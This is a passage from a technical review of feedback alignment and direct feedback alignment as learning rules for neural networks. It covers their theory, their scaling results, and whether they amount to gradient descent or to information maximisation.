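With S-shaped units, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so several settings of the weights are equally good. Backpropagation can end at any of them, depending on the starting weights, but DFA consistently ended at the one that overlapped most with the feedback vector. Similarly, the scalar network ended at 1 or −1 depending on the sign of b.

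A ReLU has no such symmetry, so enough of the student's feedback weights must happen to have the right sign, which is more likely with spare units. If the teacher has two hidden units with positive output weights, the student needs at least two positive feedback weights. With random signs, the chance of this is 25% for a student with two hidden units and about 96% for one with eight. This may be one reason FA works better in networks with many more units than the task requires.

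Refinetti and colleagues found signs of the same process in networks with four layers of weights, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained pairs of networks from different starting weights and compared the final weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was at most 0.01 with backpropagation, but between 0.5 and 1 with DFA when both networks in a pair used the same feedback matrices, so these matrices largely determined the final weights.

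Their theory also suggests why DFA fails in convolutional networks. In a deep network, each weight matrix has to align with a product of two random feedback matrices. But a convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere, so its full weight matrix is mostly zeros and repeated blocks. No setting of the filters can make such a matrix resemble a product of random ones.

### High alignment with poor learning

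Chu and Bacho (2023) argued in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* that alignment may be a by-product of successful training and not its cause. The FA update is zero wherever the output error is zero, so FA can stop at the same points as backpropagation. It stays near such a point only if its updates there do not raise the loss, which requires an angle of at most 90 degrees between the FA and backpropagation updates. A network that has settled will therefore show alignment even if alignment did not cause it to settle there.

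They illustrated this by swapping weights between two networks halfway through training on MNIST. When the backpropagation network received the FA network's weights, it stayed close to them. When the FA network received the backpropagation network's weights, its accuracy dropped at once and it moved away from them, because FA can settle only at solutions that suit its particular feedback matrices.

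To test whether alignment drives early learning, Chu and Bacho also trained networks with backpropagation after rotating each hidden-layer gradient by a chosen angle in a random direction. After five updates, FA was more accurate than these networks at the same average alignment, so the part of the FA signal that does not follow the gradient seems to help. One possible reason is that the random rotations changed at every step and tended to cancel, while FA sends similar errors through the same matrix every time. The hidden activities therefore move consistently, in directions that the output layer can learn to use. However, the comparison covers only five updates, so it does not show what happens later in training.

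In another test, Chu and Bacho started one network with forward weights proportional to its feedback weights, one with only the signs matched, and one with unrelated weights. The network with unrelated weights began with the least alignment but learned best. They present this as a single example and do not claim that alignment is harmful in general. They also produced networks that stayed almost perfectly aligned and learned nothing, by starting with forward weights of 1 and −1 identical to the feedback weights.

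Robertson and Koyejo's formula for how fast the loss falls helps explain these cases. It multiplies the size of the gradient, the size of the FA update and the cosine of the angle between them. Large starting weights saturate tanh units, which makes both sizes tiny, so the loss barely falls even when the alignment is perfect. Alignment determines whether a small hidden update lowers the loss at that moment, but it does not alone determine how fast the loss falls or how good the final features are.

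*A Geometric Interpretation of Feedback Alignment* (Stöckel, Stewart and Eliasmith, 2019) describes what FA does to features without mentioning the gradient. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to inputs in a certain direction, and its feedback weights make it sensitive to certain errors. FA turns the unit towards inputs that activate it and produce those errors. Stöckel and colleagues trained 20 hidden units to multiply two numbers, a continuous version of the XOR problem, and recomputed the best output weights after every pass through the data. The best directions for this task are the diagonals of the input plane, where the errors were also largest. FA turned the units towards the diagonals faster than backpropagation did, although its final error was slightly higher. The paper also cites an XOR-like task with three bands that backpropagation can learn and FA cannot, for reasons that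 were still unclear.

More recent work shows how misleading a measured angle can be. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, trained residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, on CIFAR-10. As a control, they froze the blocks at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them:

| Training of the blocks | Accuracy | Average cosine with the gradient |
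|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 |
| None (frozen) | 34.9% | – |
| FA | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| DFA | 29.7% | 0.19 |

Both feedback rules had clearly positive alignment and accuracy well above the 10% expected by chance. But FA did no better than leaving the blocks untrained, and DFA did worse.

Part of the problem is averaging. In a related network with four blocks, the cosine for FA was 0.95 in the deepest block and about 0.01 in the shallowest, so the average of 0.23 was far from both. The DFA measurements were also faulty because nothing in the rule limited the size of the blocks' outputs. Activity at the top of the network grew from about 10² to 10⁸, which made the true gradient so small that the software was comparing the DFA signal with little more than rounding error. Faulty measurement cannot explain everything, however, because Hao and colleagues found that even valid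 cosines ranked the methods differently from direct tests of whether the trained blocks were useful.

### Updates that keep repeating the same directions

FA also fails in convolutional networks when each feedback matrix has the same shape as the filters it replaces. The filters can then align with the feedback, so the mismatch that Refinetti and colleagues identified cannot be the only cause of the failure. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, instead studied how many different directions the updates cover.

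They measured this by effective rank, which is calculated from a matrix's singular values, its strengths in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy (with natural logarithms) of these values after they are scaled to add up to 1. A matrix with two equally strong directions has an effective rank of 2, while one whose two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has an effective rank of about 1.4.

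Boeshertz and colleagues found that, in networks with four convolutional layers, the effective rank of FA's updates dropped sharply as the weights began to align. They also measured the effective rank of a set of 100 updates from different points in training. It was close to the maximum of 100 with backpropagation, but with FA it stayed below 20 and ended at 12. The upper layers aligned with their feedback, but the lower ones did not. They attribute this to early alignment, which confines the updates to a few directions and so stops further alignment.

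To test this, they trained the networks with Muon, an optimiser that gives all directions in an update equal strength. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59.5% to 69.5%, and alignment improved in every layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of examples, had a similar effect. When they restricted every update to its two or five strongest directions, FA collapsed but backpropagation was barely affected. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they intervened both to strengthen and to weaken the effect. However, batch normalisation also helps training in other ways, which the experiments did not separate out.

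### How far feedback alignment scales

The 2026 experiments show that plain FA still fails in deep convolutional networks. Boeshertz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with it and reached 1.4% accuracy, barely above chance. Muon and batch normalisation together raised this to 46.1%, but backpropagation reached 76.8% at best.

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, attribute the weakness of DFA to a different limitation, its use of the same feedback matrix for every input. In backpropagation, the matrix that carries the output error to a layer depends on the layer's current activity, because the layers above are nonlinear. Lin and colleagues therefore give each hidden layer a small network, train it to predict the label from that layer's activity, and use its derivatives as the feedback. This replaces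 DFA's fixed random feedback with feedback that is learned and depends on the layer's activity, but the small networks learn by gradient descent.

This version, called NDFA, matched backpropagation on CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, an older convolutional design, scoring 61.7% against 61.3%. The deeper ResNet-32 still left a large gap. The table compares the accuracy of the basic rules with the best modified version in each set of experiments:

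| Task and network | Backpropagation | Basic rule | Modified rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 77.5% | 73.1% (DFA) | – | Nøkland |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.2% | 60.6% (DFA) | 81.5% (NDFA) | Lin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 68.0% | 15.2% (DFA) | 50.5% (NDFA) | Lin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.8% | 1.4% (FA) | 46.1% (Muon and batch normalisation) | Boeshertz and colleagues |
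| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), ResNet-18 | 50.0% | 0.7% (FA) | 24.3% (Muon and batch normalisation) | Boeshertz and colleagues |

On the full ImageNet, plain FA also falls far behind backpropagation. But *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* lists a 2024 result for Product Feedback Alignment, a variant that avoids explicitly matching the feedback weights to the forward weights. With ResNet-18, its best version reached 69.3% accuracy, against 69.7% for backpropagation. The review found no demonstration with larger networks such as ResNet-50 or GPT-scale language models.

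DFA has done better in some networks that are not convolutional. Refinetti and colleagues cite 2020 work by Launay and colleagues, in which DFA trained several modern designs, including transformers, to perform comparably to networks trained with carefully tuned backpropagation. But in the residual networks of Hao and colleagues, which were also not convolutional, DFA did worse than leaving the blocks untrained.

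## What it means for a rule not to follow a gradient

Feedback alignment sends errors back through a random matrix, so it never computes the loss gradient. That alone says little about how it learns, because "not following a gradient" can mean at least four things:

- The rule does not compute the loss gradient.
- Its updates are not proportional to the loss gradient.
- Its updates are not the gradient of any function.
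- It does not reduce the loss, even on average.

A learning rule may move along the gradient on average without ever computing it. Even if a rule's updates are not the gradient of any function, they may still bring the loss to zero.

### Following the gradient without computing it

One simple rule adds a small random change to every weight, keeps the change if the loss falls and reverses it if the loss rises. The rule uses no derivatives, but its average update still points in the direction of steepest descent. This is because, over many random changes, the movements perpendicular to the gradient cancel, while the movement along the gradient is always downhill.

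The drawback is that updates of this kind are noisy. Raman and O'Leary (2021) calculated in *Frozen algorithms* that, with N weights, the average cosine between a single update and the negative gradient is √(2/(πN)), which is about 0.08 for 100 weights and 0.0008 for a million.

They also argue that every learning rule has to move against the gradient on average, including those that researchers call gradient-free. For a small weight change δ, the loss changes by approximately

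∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where ∇L is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a partly trained network, random changes usually do harm, which means that the second term tends to be positive. The loss then falls only if the first term is negative and large enough to outweigh it.

Richards and Kording (2023) apply similar reasoning to neuroscience in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*. If small changes improve performance only when they correlate with a gradient, then physiologists looking for useful synaptic changes have in effect been looking for approximate gradients. The brain could make such changes without calculating derivatives. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, for example, uses gradient descent to model how monkeys' visual cortex changes after object training, but treats it as a way to simulate useful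 changes rather than as the brain's mechanism.

### The gradient depends on how the weights are measured

Whether an update is proportional to the gradient depends on the choice of units. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of minimising (x − 1)² for a positive number x. At x = 2, gradient descent on x moves it at a rate of −2. If x is instead described by its square root, gradient descent on the square root moves x at a rate of −16.

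Changing coordinates affects only the speed of gradient descent when there is one variable, but can also change its path when there are several. If a network's outgoing weight w is written as 10u, gradient descent on u moves w 100 times faster than gradient descent on w does, while the incoming weights move as before. The combined update is no longer proportional to the original gradient, although it is still gradient descent in the new coordinates.

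More generally, a rule can multiply the gradient by a positive definite matrix. This is a symmetric matrix that turns every vector by less than 90 degrees, so the update still reduces the loss if the step is small. Such a matrix defines a metric, a way of measuring distances between weight settings, and the update is the direction of steepest descent under that metric. Many authors call this natural gradient descent, though the term originally referred to one metric from statistics.

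### Updates that are the gradient of no function

In the scalar network of the previous section, where e = 1 − wv, feedback alignment changes the incoming weight v at the rate be and the outgoing weight w at the rate ve. Suppose these rates were the slopes of some function F(v, w), so that ∂F/∂v = be and ∂F/∂w = ve. Differentiating F by v and then by w must give the same result as differentiating in the opposite order. But

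∂(be)/∂w = −bv

∂(ve)/∂v = 1 − 2vw

The two cross-derivatives agree only along a curve, so no function has these slopes throughout any region of the plane. Backpropagation uses w·e instead of b·e, which makes both cross-derivatives equal to 1 − 2vw.

The mismatch also appears when the slopes are added up along a path. Suppose b = 0.5 and the weights move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Changing v first and then w gives a total rise in F of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while changing w first gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. No function can rise by both amounts between the same two points. For backpropagation, both routes give 0.5, which is how far the loss falls.

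Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, apply the same test to larger linear networks and find that feedback alignment cannot follow a gradient unless the matrix BW is symmetric, which is unlikely when B is random. Even a symmetric BW is not enough. In the scalar network, BW is the single number bw, which is always symmetric, but the cross-derivatives between the two layers still differ.

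Feedback alignment can nevertheless converge. According to *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021), Lillicrap and colleagues had noticed that feedback alignment does not minimise any loss function, so the usual convergence proofs do not apply. The paper gives a different proof that covers nonlinear networks. In its simulations, alignment with the gradient could fade as networks became wider unless training included regularisation, so convergence and alignment need separate proofs.

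### When the loss rises first

In the scalar network, the error changes at the rate

de/dt = −(v² + bw) e

The loss, ½e², therefore falls when v² + bw is positive and rises when that sum is negative. The v² term comes from updating the outgoing weight, which always lowers the loss. The bw term comes from updating the incoming weight, which lowers the loss only if b and w have the same sign.

With b = 0.5, a start at v = 0.1 and w = −1 makes v² + bw equal to −0.49, so the loss rises at first:

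| Stage | v | w | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| Loss at its highest | 0.58 | −0.67 | −0.39 | 0.97 |
| w changes sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| End | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Until the outgoing weight w changes sign, every update to the incoming weight v pushes the output in the wrong direction. The loss starts falling before then only because w changes faster as v grows. Once w has changed sign, updates to both weights reduce the loss.

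Feedback alignment can move away from an almost perfect solution. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) shows that the sign of v² + bw also determines which solutions are stable. With b = 0.5, the weights v = −0.5 and w = −2 give exactly the right output, but v² + bw is −0.75, so any small error grows. When training starts nearby, at w = −1.9, the loss climbs from 0.001 to about 2.45 before falling to zero at a different solution, near v = 1.66 and w = 0.60. Under gradient descent, every solution in this network is stable.

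In all these cases the loss does eventually reach zero. Ninou and colleagues constructed a rule for which it may not. Their rule takes gradient descent and reverses the sign of some of the updates. In a network with two weights, reversing the outgoing one gives

dv/dt = w e

dw/dt = −v e

The sum v² + w² then stays constant, so the weights move around a circle. The correct output requires vw = 1, which is possible only if v² + w² is at least 2. If the weights start at v = w = 0.5, they circle forever, and the loss rises and falls in a repeating cycle.

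In larger networks, reversing a few updates can speed up training. Ninou and colleagues trained networks with 100 inputs and 10 tanh hidden units to imitate another network. Reversing the updates of one of the 1,010 weights made training converge faster than gradient descent, apparently because the temporary rise in the loss helped the weights escape from flat regions. Training still converged faster when up to half of the output layer's weights had their updates reversed. Reversals in the hidden layer were riskier. In linear networks with more than about 0.3 inputs per hidden unit, they could make the weights fluctuate chaotically and never settle. So we can't tell whether a rule learns just from knowing that its updates are not the gradient of any function.

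### Rewriting any improving rule as a gradient rule

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that if a rule steadily lowers a differentiable loss in small enough steps, its updates can be written as a positive definite matrix times the negative gradient.

Write y for the negative gradient and g for the rule's update. The loss falls when y·g is positive, meaning that the angle between them is below 90 degrees. The task is to find a positive definite matrix M with Mg = y, because the update is then g = M⁻¹y. Shoji and colleagues use

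M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g. Applying M to g makes every term in the sum vanish and leaves y, as required. To check that M is positive definite, take any nonzero vector x:

xᵀMx = (x·y)²/(y·g) + Σ (x·uᵢ)²

This is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, so it can be zero only if every square is zero. But then x would be perpendicular to every uᵢ, and so parallel to g, and also perpendicular to y, which is impossible when y·g is positive. Shoji and colleagues also proved that every matrix that meets these requirements has this form.

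For the scalar network with b = 0.5, v = 1 and w = 0, the error is 1. Listing v before w, the negative gradient is y = (0, 1), because changing v has no effect on the output while w is zero. The feedback alignment update is g = (0.5, 1). The vector (1, −0.5) is perpendicular to g, and the formula gives

M = [1, −0.5; −0.5, 1.25]

M⁻¹ = [1.25, 0.5; 0.5, 1]

with semicolons separating the rows. Multiplying M⁻¹ by (0, 1) gives (0.5, 1), the feedback alignment update. The off-diagonal 0.5 turns a slope in w into a movement of v.

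The matrix may have to distort distances severely. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, measures how unequally it stretches different directions. If ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient, the lowest condition number that any suitable matrix can have is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

The condition number is 1 when the update points along the negative gradient, about 14 at 60 degrees and about 525 at 85 degrees, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. But a low value does not guarantee useful learning. In the residual networks of Hao and colleagues, feedback alignment did no better than leaving the blocks untrained, even though its average cosine corresponds to a condition number of only about 15.

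For finite steps, the largest step the theorem permits shrinks as the update approaches a right angle to the gradient. For random updates, the theorem applies to their average. The loss may rise temporarily, as long as it is lower at the end of every time window of some fixed length than at the start. Shoji and colleagues handle this case by replacing the loss with its average over the window. The bad start in the table qualifies, because the loss is back below its initial value after about 1.3 units of time.

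Averaging changes what the theorem means, though, because the average loss over the coming window depends on where the rule will take the weights. The rule therefore helps define the function it descends. This matters when feedback alignment starts from zero weights. The gradient of the original loss is zero there, but feedback alignment still moves v, and no matrix can turn a zero vector into a nonzero one.

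Shoji and colleagues also calculated the matrix while training a simple linear network on MNIST with feedback alignment. The loss sometimes rose from one step to the next, but its average fell. Ninou and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover the rule that moves two weights around a circle, because no function can keep falling along a path that returns to its starting point.

### A matrix chosen after the fact

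One objection is that the matrix is built from the update it is supposed to explain. Every rule that improves the objective has such a matrix, so finding one does not explain why the rule works.

Four years earlier, Surace and colleagues had pointed out that a loss function alone does not predict how the weights will move, because each metric gives a different path. For n weights, a metric has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, and each can vary with the weights. That is 3 entries for the scalar network and about 500 billion for a network with a million weights. With so many entries free to vary, a good fit is not evidence for gradient descent.

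Surace and colleagues recommend choosing the metric first and then testing whether the updates follow the gradient it defines. A theory tested this way could fail, so its success would be some evidence for it. For a brain, the metric might treat two synaptic changes as equally large if they use the same amount of energy, or if they change synaptic strength by the same percentage. It might also have to treat all neurons of the same type alike.

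The choice of objective has the same problem. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2024) points out that infinitely many objectives share any given minimum, so a network that ends up with high label information may have been optimising a different objective.

The objection is right that the theorem does not explain feedback alignment. Shoji and colleagues go too far in concluding that it supports the idea that gradients are fundamental to all learning. The theorem shows only that improvement in small steps can always be redescribed in terms of a gradient. The angle to that gradient can vary between rules, so it needs to be measured.

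### Raising information also follows a gradient

The theorem still limits information-based explanations. Let J be a differentiable measure of the label information in a hidden layer. Applied to the loss −J, the theorem implies that any rule that steadily raises J in small steps makes updates equal to a positive definite matrix times the gradient of J. Such a rule may not use the gradient of the network's error, but it follows the gradient of J in this broad sense.

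If feedback alignment lowers the error and raises J, it is a natural gradient method for both, with a different matrix for each. Writing it as a natural gradient method for J therefore gives no reason to prefer the information-based explanation to the gradient-based one. A better test would measure which of the two gradients the updates stay closer to during training, using a metric chosen beforehand.

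Only some measures of label information meet the theorem's conditions. In a deterministic network that keeps its inputs distinct, no rule can raise I(T;Y), and on a finite dataset a binned estimate of I(T;Y) has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Usable information is often differentiable, for example when the readouts are linear and their best weights change smoothly with the encoder. The theorem can therefore apply to usable information, which is also the measure that a hidden layer in an ordinary network is most likely to maximise.

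### A maximiser that needs no gradient

Decision trees are an example of maximising label information without a gradient. A decision tree classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an animal weighs more than 7 kilograms. The standard way to build one is to try every available test on the training examples and keep the one with the largest information gain, which is the mutual information between the test's result and the label.

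Suppose the training examples are four cats weighing 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilograms and four dogs weighing 2, 8, 20 and 30. The labels have an entropy of 1 bit. Only seven thresholds divide the animals differently:

| Threshold (kg) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 14 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The algorithm compares all seven and picks 7 kilograms. A gradient would not help, because the gain changes only when the threshold passes an animal, and there are none between 6.1 and 7.9. A search that started at 2.5 and compared only neighbouring thresholds would also stop immediately, because the gain is lower on both sides. The theorem of Shoji and colleagues does not apply, because the measure is not differentiable and the algorithm does not take small steps.

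This method maximises information only one test at a time. In the XOR problem, testing either input first gains 0 bits, although the two tests together identify the label. Trying all combinations instead quickly becomes impossible, because a hidden layer with 1,000 weights, each limited to two values, would have about 10³⁰¹ settings to compare. Feedback alignment computes one small update from the current error and applies it without checking whether a different update would have raised the label information more.

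## How label information reaches the hidden weights

Label information can reach the hidden weights only through the teaching signal. An algorithm that builds a decision tree, by contrast, looks up the labels directly whenever it compares two tests.

The label information in the training signal that reaches the hidden weights is different from I(T;Y), the label information in the layer's activity. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, unrelated to the inputs. The activity for a new example then carries no information about its label, because the input has none. But during training the output error is Y − Ŷ, so anyone who knows the output Ŷ can work out the label from the error, gaining a full bit per example. In a symmetry detector with frozen hidden weights, the activity carries all the label information even though none of it reaches those weights.

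### Why the labels have to reach the hidden weights

Baldi and Sadowski (2015) point out in *A Theory of Local Learning* that if a synapse were the size of a fist, the violin bow it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away. They argue that information about the correct answers must travel back over that distance by some physical route, which they call the learning channel.

Their argument starts from the gradient. For the weight from unit j to hidden unit i, the negative gradient is the average over the training examples of

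δᵢ tⱼ

The activity tⱼ of unit j depends on the input and the weights below. The backpropagated error δᵢ depends on the label and the weights above. At any minimum of the loss, the average of δᵢtⱼ is zero, and whether it is zero generally depends on the labels.

Some learning rules change a weight using only its current value and the activities of the two units it connects. If such a rule trains a network twice on the same photographs from the same starting point, the hidden weights come out identical even if the labels are cat or dog the first time and indoors or outdoors the second. In general, those weights cannot be optimal for both tasks.

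For example, Oja's rule, which Baldi and Sadowski study, turns a linear unit towards the direction in which its inputs vary most. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent, with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 1. A single hidden unit then ends up copying x₁. If the correct answer is x₁, an outgoing weight of 1 removes all the error. If the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, the best outgoing weight is still 1, but an error of x₂ remains. Backpropagation would multiply this error by x₂, giving an average product of 1, and so raise the weight from x₂. Oja's rule leaves that weight at zero, because nothing in the inputs shows that x₂ affects the correct answer.

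The argument requires label information to travel back to the hidden weights, but that information need not be a gradient. Baldi and Sadowski demonstrated this with a network of threshold units, which are either on or off and have no useful derivative. The network had to reproduce its own 100-bit input through a layer of only ten units. To train a hidden layer, they tried many possible activities for it, ran each one through the layers above, and used the one that gave the best output as the layer's target. A simple local rule then moved the weights towards that target. This trained the network reasonably well. The ten-unit layer has 1,024 possible activities, so each choice of target delivers at most 10 bits.

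### Where the argument does not hold

Baldi and Sadowski say that rules without label information fail "in most cases", and describe their proof as one that would satisfy a physicist. They exclude tasks with so few examples that the output layer can fit them using random hidden features, and data generated by a network whose own deep weights are random or depend only on the inputs.

The Oja example gives another exception, in which a rule that ignores the labels can reach a point where the gradient is zero but the network has learned nothing. If the correct answer is x₂ alone, a hidden unit that copies x₁ is useless, and the best outgoing weight is zero. Backpropagation then sends no signal to the hidden unit, so the gradient is zero.

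Small problems can make such rules look better than they are. Baldi and Sadowski trained two-layer networks in which only the output layer had access to the labels. These networks learned all 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs, including XOR, and all 256 functions of three. But Baldi and Sadowski sometimes tried several random starts and counted a function as learned if one of them worked. Picking the successful start uses the labels to choose the hidden weights. They say these results raise false hope, and report that the same approach failed on MNIST.

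A network can perform well above chance even when its hidden layers are untrained. In *Learning in the Machine*, Baldi, Sadowski and Lu (2016) trained only the output layer of a network with four random hidden layers of 100 units. It classified 84.7% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 97.9% with backpropagation. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 47.9% and 83.4%. These gaps show how much accuracy improved when the hidden layers also received the teaching signal.

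### Capacity as bits about the gradient

Baldi and Sadowski define the capacity of a learning channel as the number of bits about the gradient that reach each weight, divided by the number of operations per weight needed to compute and deliver them. This differs from Shannon's channel capacity, which is the most information a channel can carry per use and doesn't take the number of operations into account.

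Their estimates are rough formulas for large networks. The table applies them to a network with a million weights and 1,000 units, which stores each number in 32 bits:

| Method | Bits per weight | Operations per weight | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change all weights at random and report whether the loss fell | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Change one weight at a time and report whether the loss fell | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
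| Change one weight at a time and report by how much the loss changed | 32 | 1,000,000 | 0.000032 |
| Change one unit's activity at a time and report by how much the loss changed | 32 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| Backpropagation | 32 | 1 | 32 |

The third and fourth methods find the same gradient as backpropagation but need far more computation, which is why engineers prefer backpropagation to trial and error.

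Baldi and Sadowski's definition guarantees backpropagation the highest possible score, so their result doesn't show that it is the best way to learn. Only bits about the gradient count, no weight can receive more than 32 of them, and every method needs at least one operation per weight. Any method that delivers the whole gradient with the fewest possible operations therefore gets the top score. Baldi and Sadowski justify counting only the gradient by noting that, for a small enough step, the change in the loss depends only on the gradient. Second derivatives would also help, but a network with a million weights has a trillion of them. This is a good reason to focus on the gradient for a single step. Over many steps, other properties of the signal may matter too, such as the consistency that may have helped feedback alignment (FA) in Chu and Bacho's tests.

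The definition also does not distinguish how many bits an update contains about the gradient from how closely it points along the gradient. An update in exactly the wrong direction contains every bit of the gradient's direction, yet it raises the loss. This difference matters for FA, which Baldi and Sadowski did not rate. FA takes about as much computation as backpropagation, so its capacity depends on how many bits its signal, Be, carries about the correct signal, Wᵀe. At the start of training, B and W are unrelated, so Be points in a direction unrelated to Wᵀe. But if the columns of B are linearly independent, a recipient with both matrices could recover e from Be and compute Wᵀe exactly. FA's capacity is therefore close to backpropagation's if the recipient has both matrices, and close to zero otherwise. As with the XOR layer, a simple recipient cannot use the information that is present.

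With ten equally common digits, the signal can carry at most 3.32 bits about each example's label, however many units receive it. Once the input and the weights are fixed, a hidden layer can receive only ten different signals, one for each digit. Most of the 32 bits sent to each unit describe the state of the network rather than the label. They include information about how wrong the network's output is and, under backpropagation, about the upper weights.

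### Random feedback as a channel

In a 2016 paper, Baldi and colleagues treated feedback alignment (FA) and direct feedback alignment (DFA) as learning channels. Neither rule passes the signal back through the upper weights, and DFA also leaves out the slopes of the activation functions in the layers above. The slope of a unit's own activation function matters more. Without it, DFA's accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.2% to 88.4%.

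To find out how precise the signal has to be, they rounded the error that each hidden unit received. At 1 bit, the unit received only the sign of its error:

| Precision of the signal | Backpropagation | FA | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 5 bits | 97.6% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| 3 bits | 96.5% | 92.5% | 93.2% |
| 1 bit | 94.6% | 89.8% | 91.6% |

Even with 1 bit per unit, all three rules scored higher than a network with untrained hidden layers, which scored 84.7%. The number of bits therefore does not limit learning on this task.

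Consistent feedback matters much more. When Baldi and colleagues drew a new random feedback matrix for every batch of examples, FA did about as badly as training the output layer alone. The signal still contained the label information, since anyone who knew the matrix could recover the error from it. But the same error pushed the hidden activity in a different direction with each batch, and the pushes cancelled out. When the researchers redrew the matrices but matched their signs to those of the forward weights, the training error fell to zero. To train the hidden weights, feedback therefore needs either a matrix that stays the same, so that the forward weights can adapt to it, or matrices that already agree with those weights.

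They also set every feedback weight to 1, so that all the units in a layer received the same signal, the sum of the output errors. Learning failed because this signal was always zero. The network's ten outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, and the ten entries of the correct answer also add up to 1, so the errors cancel.

Early in training, the feedback nearly encodes the label. The untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so every image of a 0 produces an error of roughly (0.9, −0.1, …, −0.1), and every 1 produces roughly (−0.1, 0.9, −0.1, …, −0.1). These vectors are nearly at right angles, and a random matrix that feeds a wide layer roughly preserves that angle. Baldi and colleagues suggest that random feedback works partly because it moves images of the same digit together and away from other digits.

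The claim that the random rules work "almost as well as backpropagation" fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, feedback alignment (FA) reached 70.2% accuracy and direct feedback alignment (DFA) reached 72.7%, compared with 83.4% for backpropagation.

In a second paper titled *Learning in the Machine*, Baldi, Sadowski and Lu (2017) showed in simulations that the channel can use the same nonlinear units as the forward path and that its connections can learn by the same rule, so it doesn't need special hardware. The channel may not have to exist at the start. Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, reports that neuroscientists at MIT have shown how randomly connected units can reorganise into a network that learns, given simple instructions about how and when connections should change.

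### How many dimensions the error needs

Rounding narrows the channel by reducing the precision of each unit's signal, but the channel can also be narrowed by reducing the number of independent signals a layer receives. Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, did this by writing the feedback matrix as a product, B = QP, where P compresses the error into r numbers and Q spreads them across the hidden units. The rank of B, the number of independent directions it can transmit, is then at most r.

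If P is fixed and r is smaller than the number of outputs, some errors never reach the hidden layer. With two outputs and P = (1, 1), errors of 1 and −1 add up to zero, so the hidden layer receives no error signal although both outputs are wrong. The output layer can correct these errors only if the hidden activity already contains the information it needs. Hanut and Kadmon's analysis of linear networks shows that training can still stop at a wrong solution, even though they had reason to expect better because a random projection onto fairly few dimensions roughly preserves the correlations between errors.

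Training Q alone didn't fix this, so they trained both matrices. Q's updates align it with the forward weights, while a version of Oja's rule aligns P with the directions in which the error varies most. With feedback of rank 10, a network with four layers of 512 units then matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. On subsets of CIFAR-100 with 50, 75 and 100 classes, the rank needed was again the number of classes. Narrowing the layers hurt accuracy much more than restricting the feedback did, so the network was still using its full width to represent images.

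The method also worked in a convolutional network and a transformer. In the convolutional network, accuracy fell noticeably only when Hanut and Kadmon cut the rank to an eighth of each layer's width. The narrowest layer had 64 channels, so its rank fell to 8, below the number of classes (ten).

For random feedback, this means a wide layer doesn't need a signal with hundreds of dimensions. In DFA, the feedback matrix for a 512-unit layer on a ten-class task has ten columns, so its rank is at most 10, and a random matrix almost always reaches that. DFA's weakness on hard tasks is therefore unlikely to come from sending an error with too few dimensions. Hanut and Kadmon succeeded with feedback that learned to match the forward weights, so their result supports low-dimensional feedback but not fixed random feedback. They describe their method as a form of gradient descent.

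This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Boeshertz and colleagues that FA suffers because its updates cover too few directions, since the two studies measured different things. A ten-dimensional error can still produce varied weight changes over a training run, because the hidden activities and the feedback matrices keep changing.

### Teaching signals in the dendrites of mice

Neuroscientists have long known that chemicals such as dopamine could carry teaching signals in the brain. These chemicals reach large groups of neurons at once, but they give every neuron in the group roughly the same signal. It is harder to tell whether neurons also receive individual signals, as hidden units do under backpropagation and FA.

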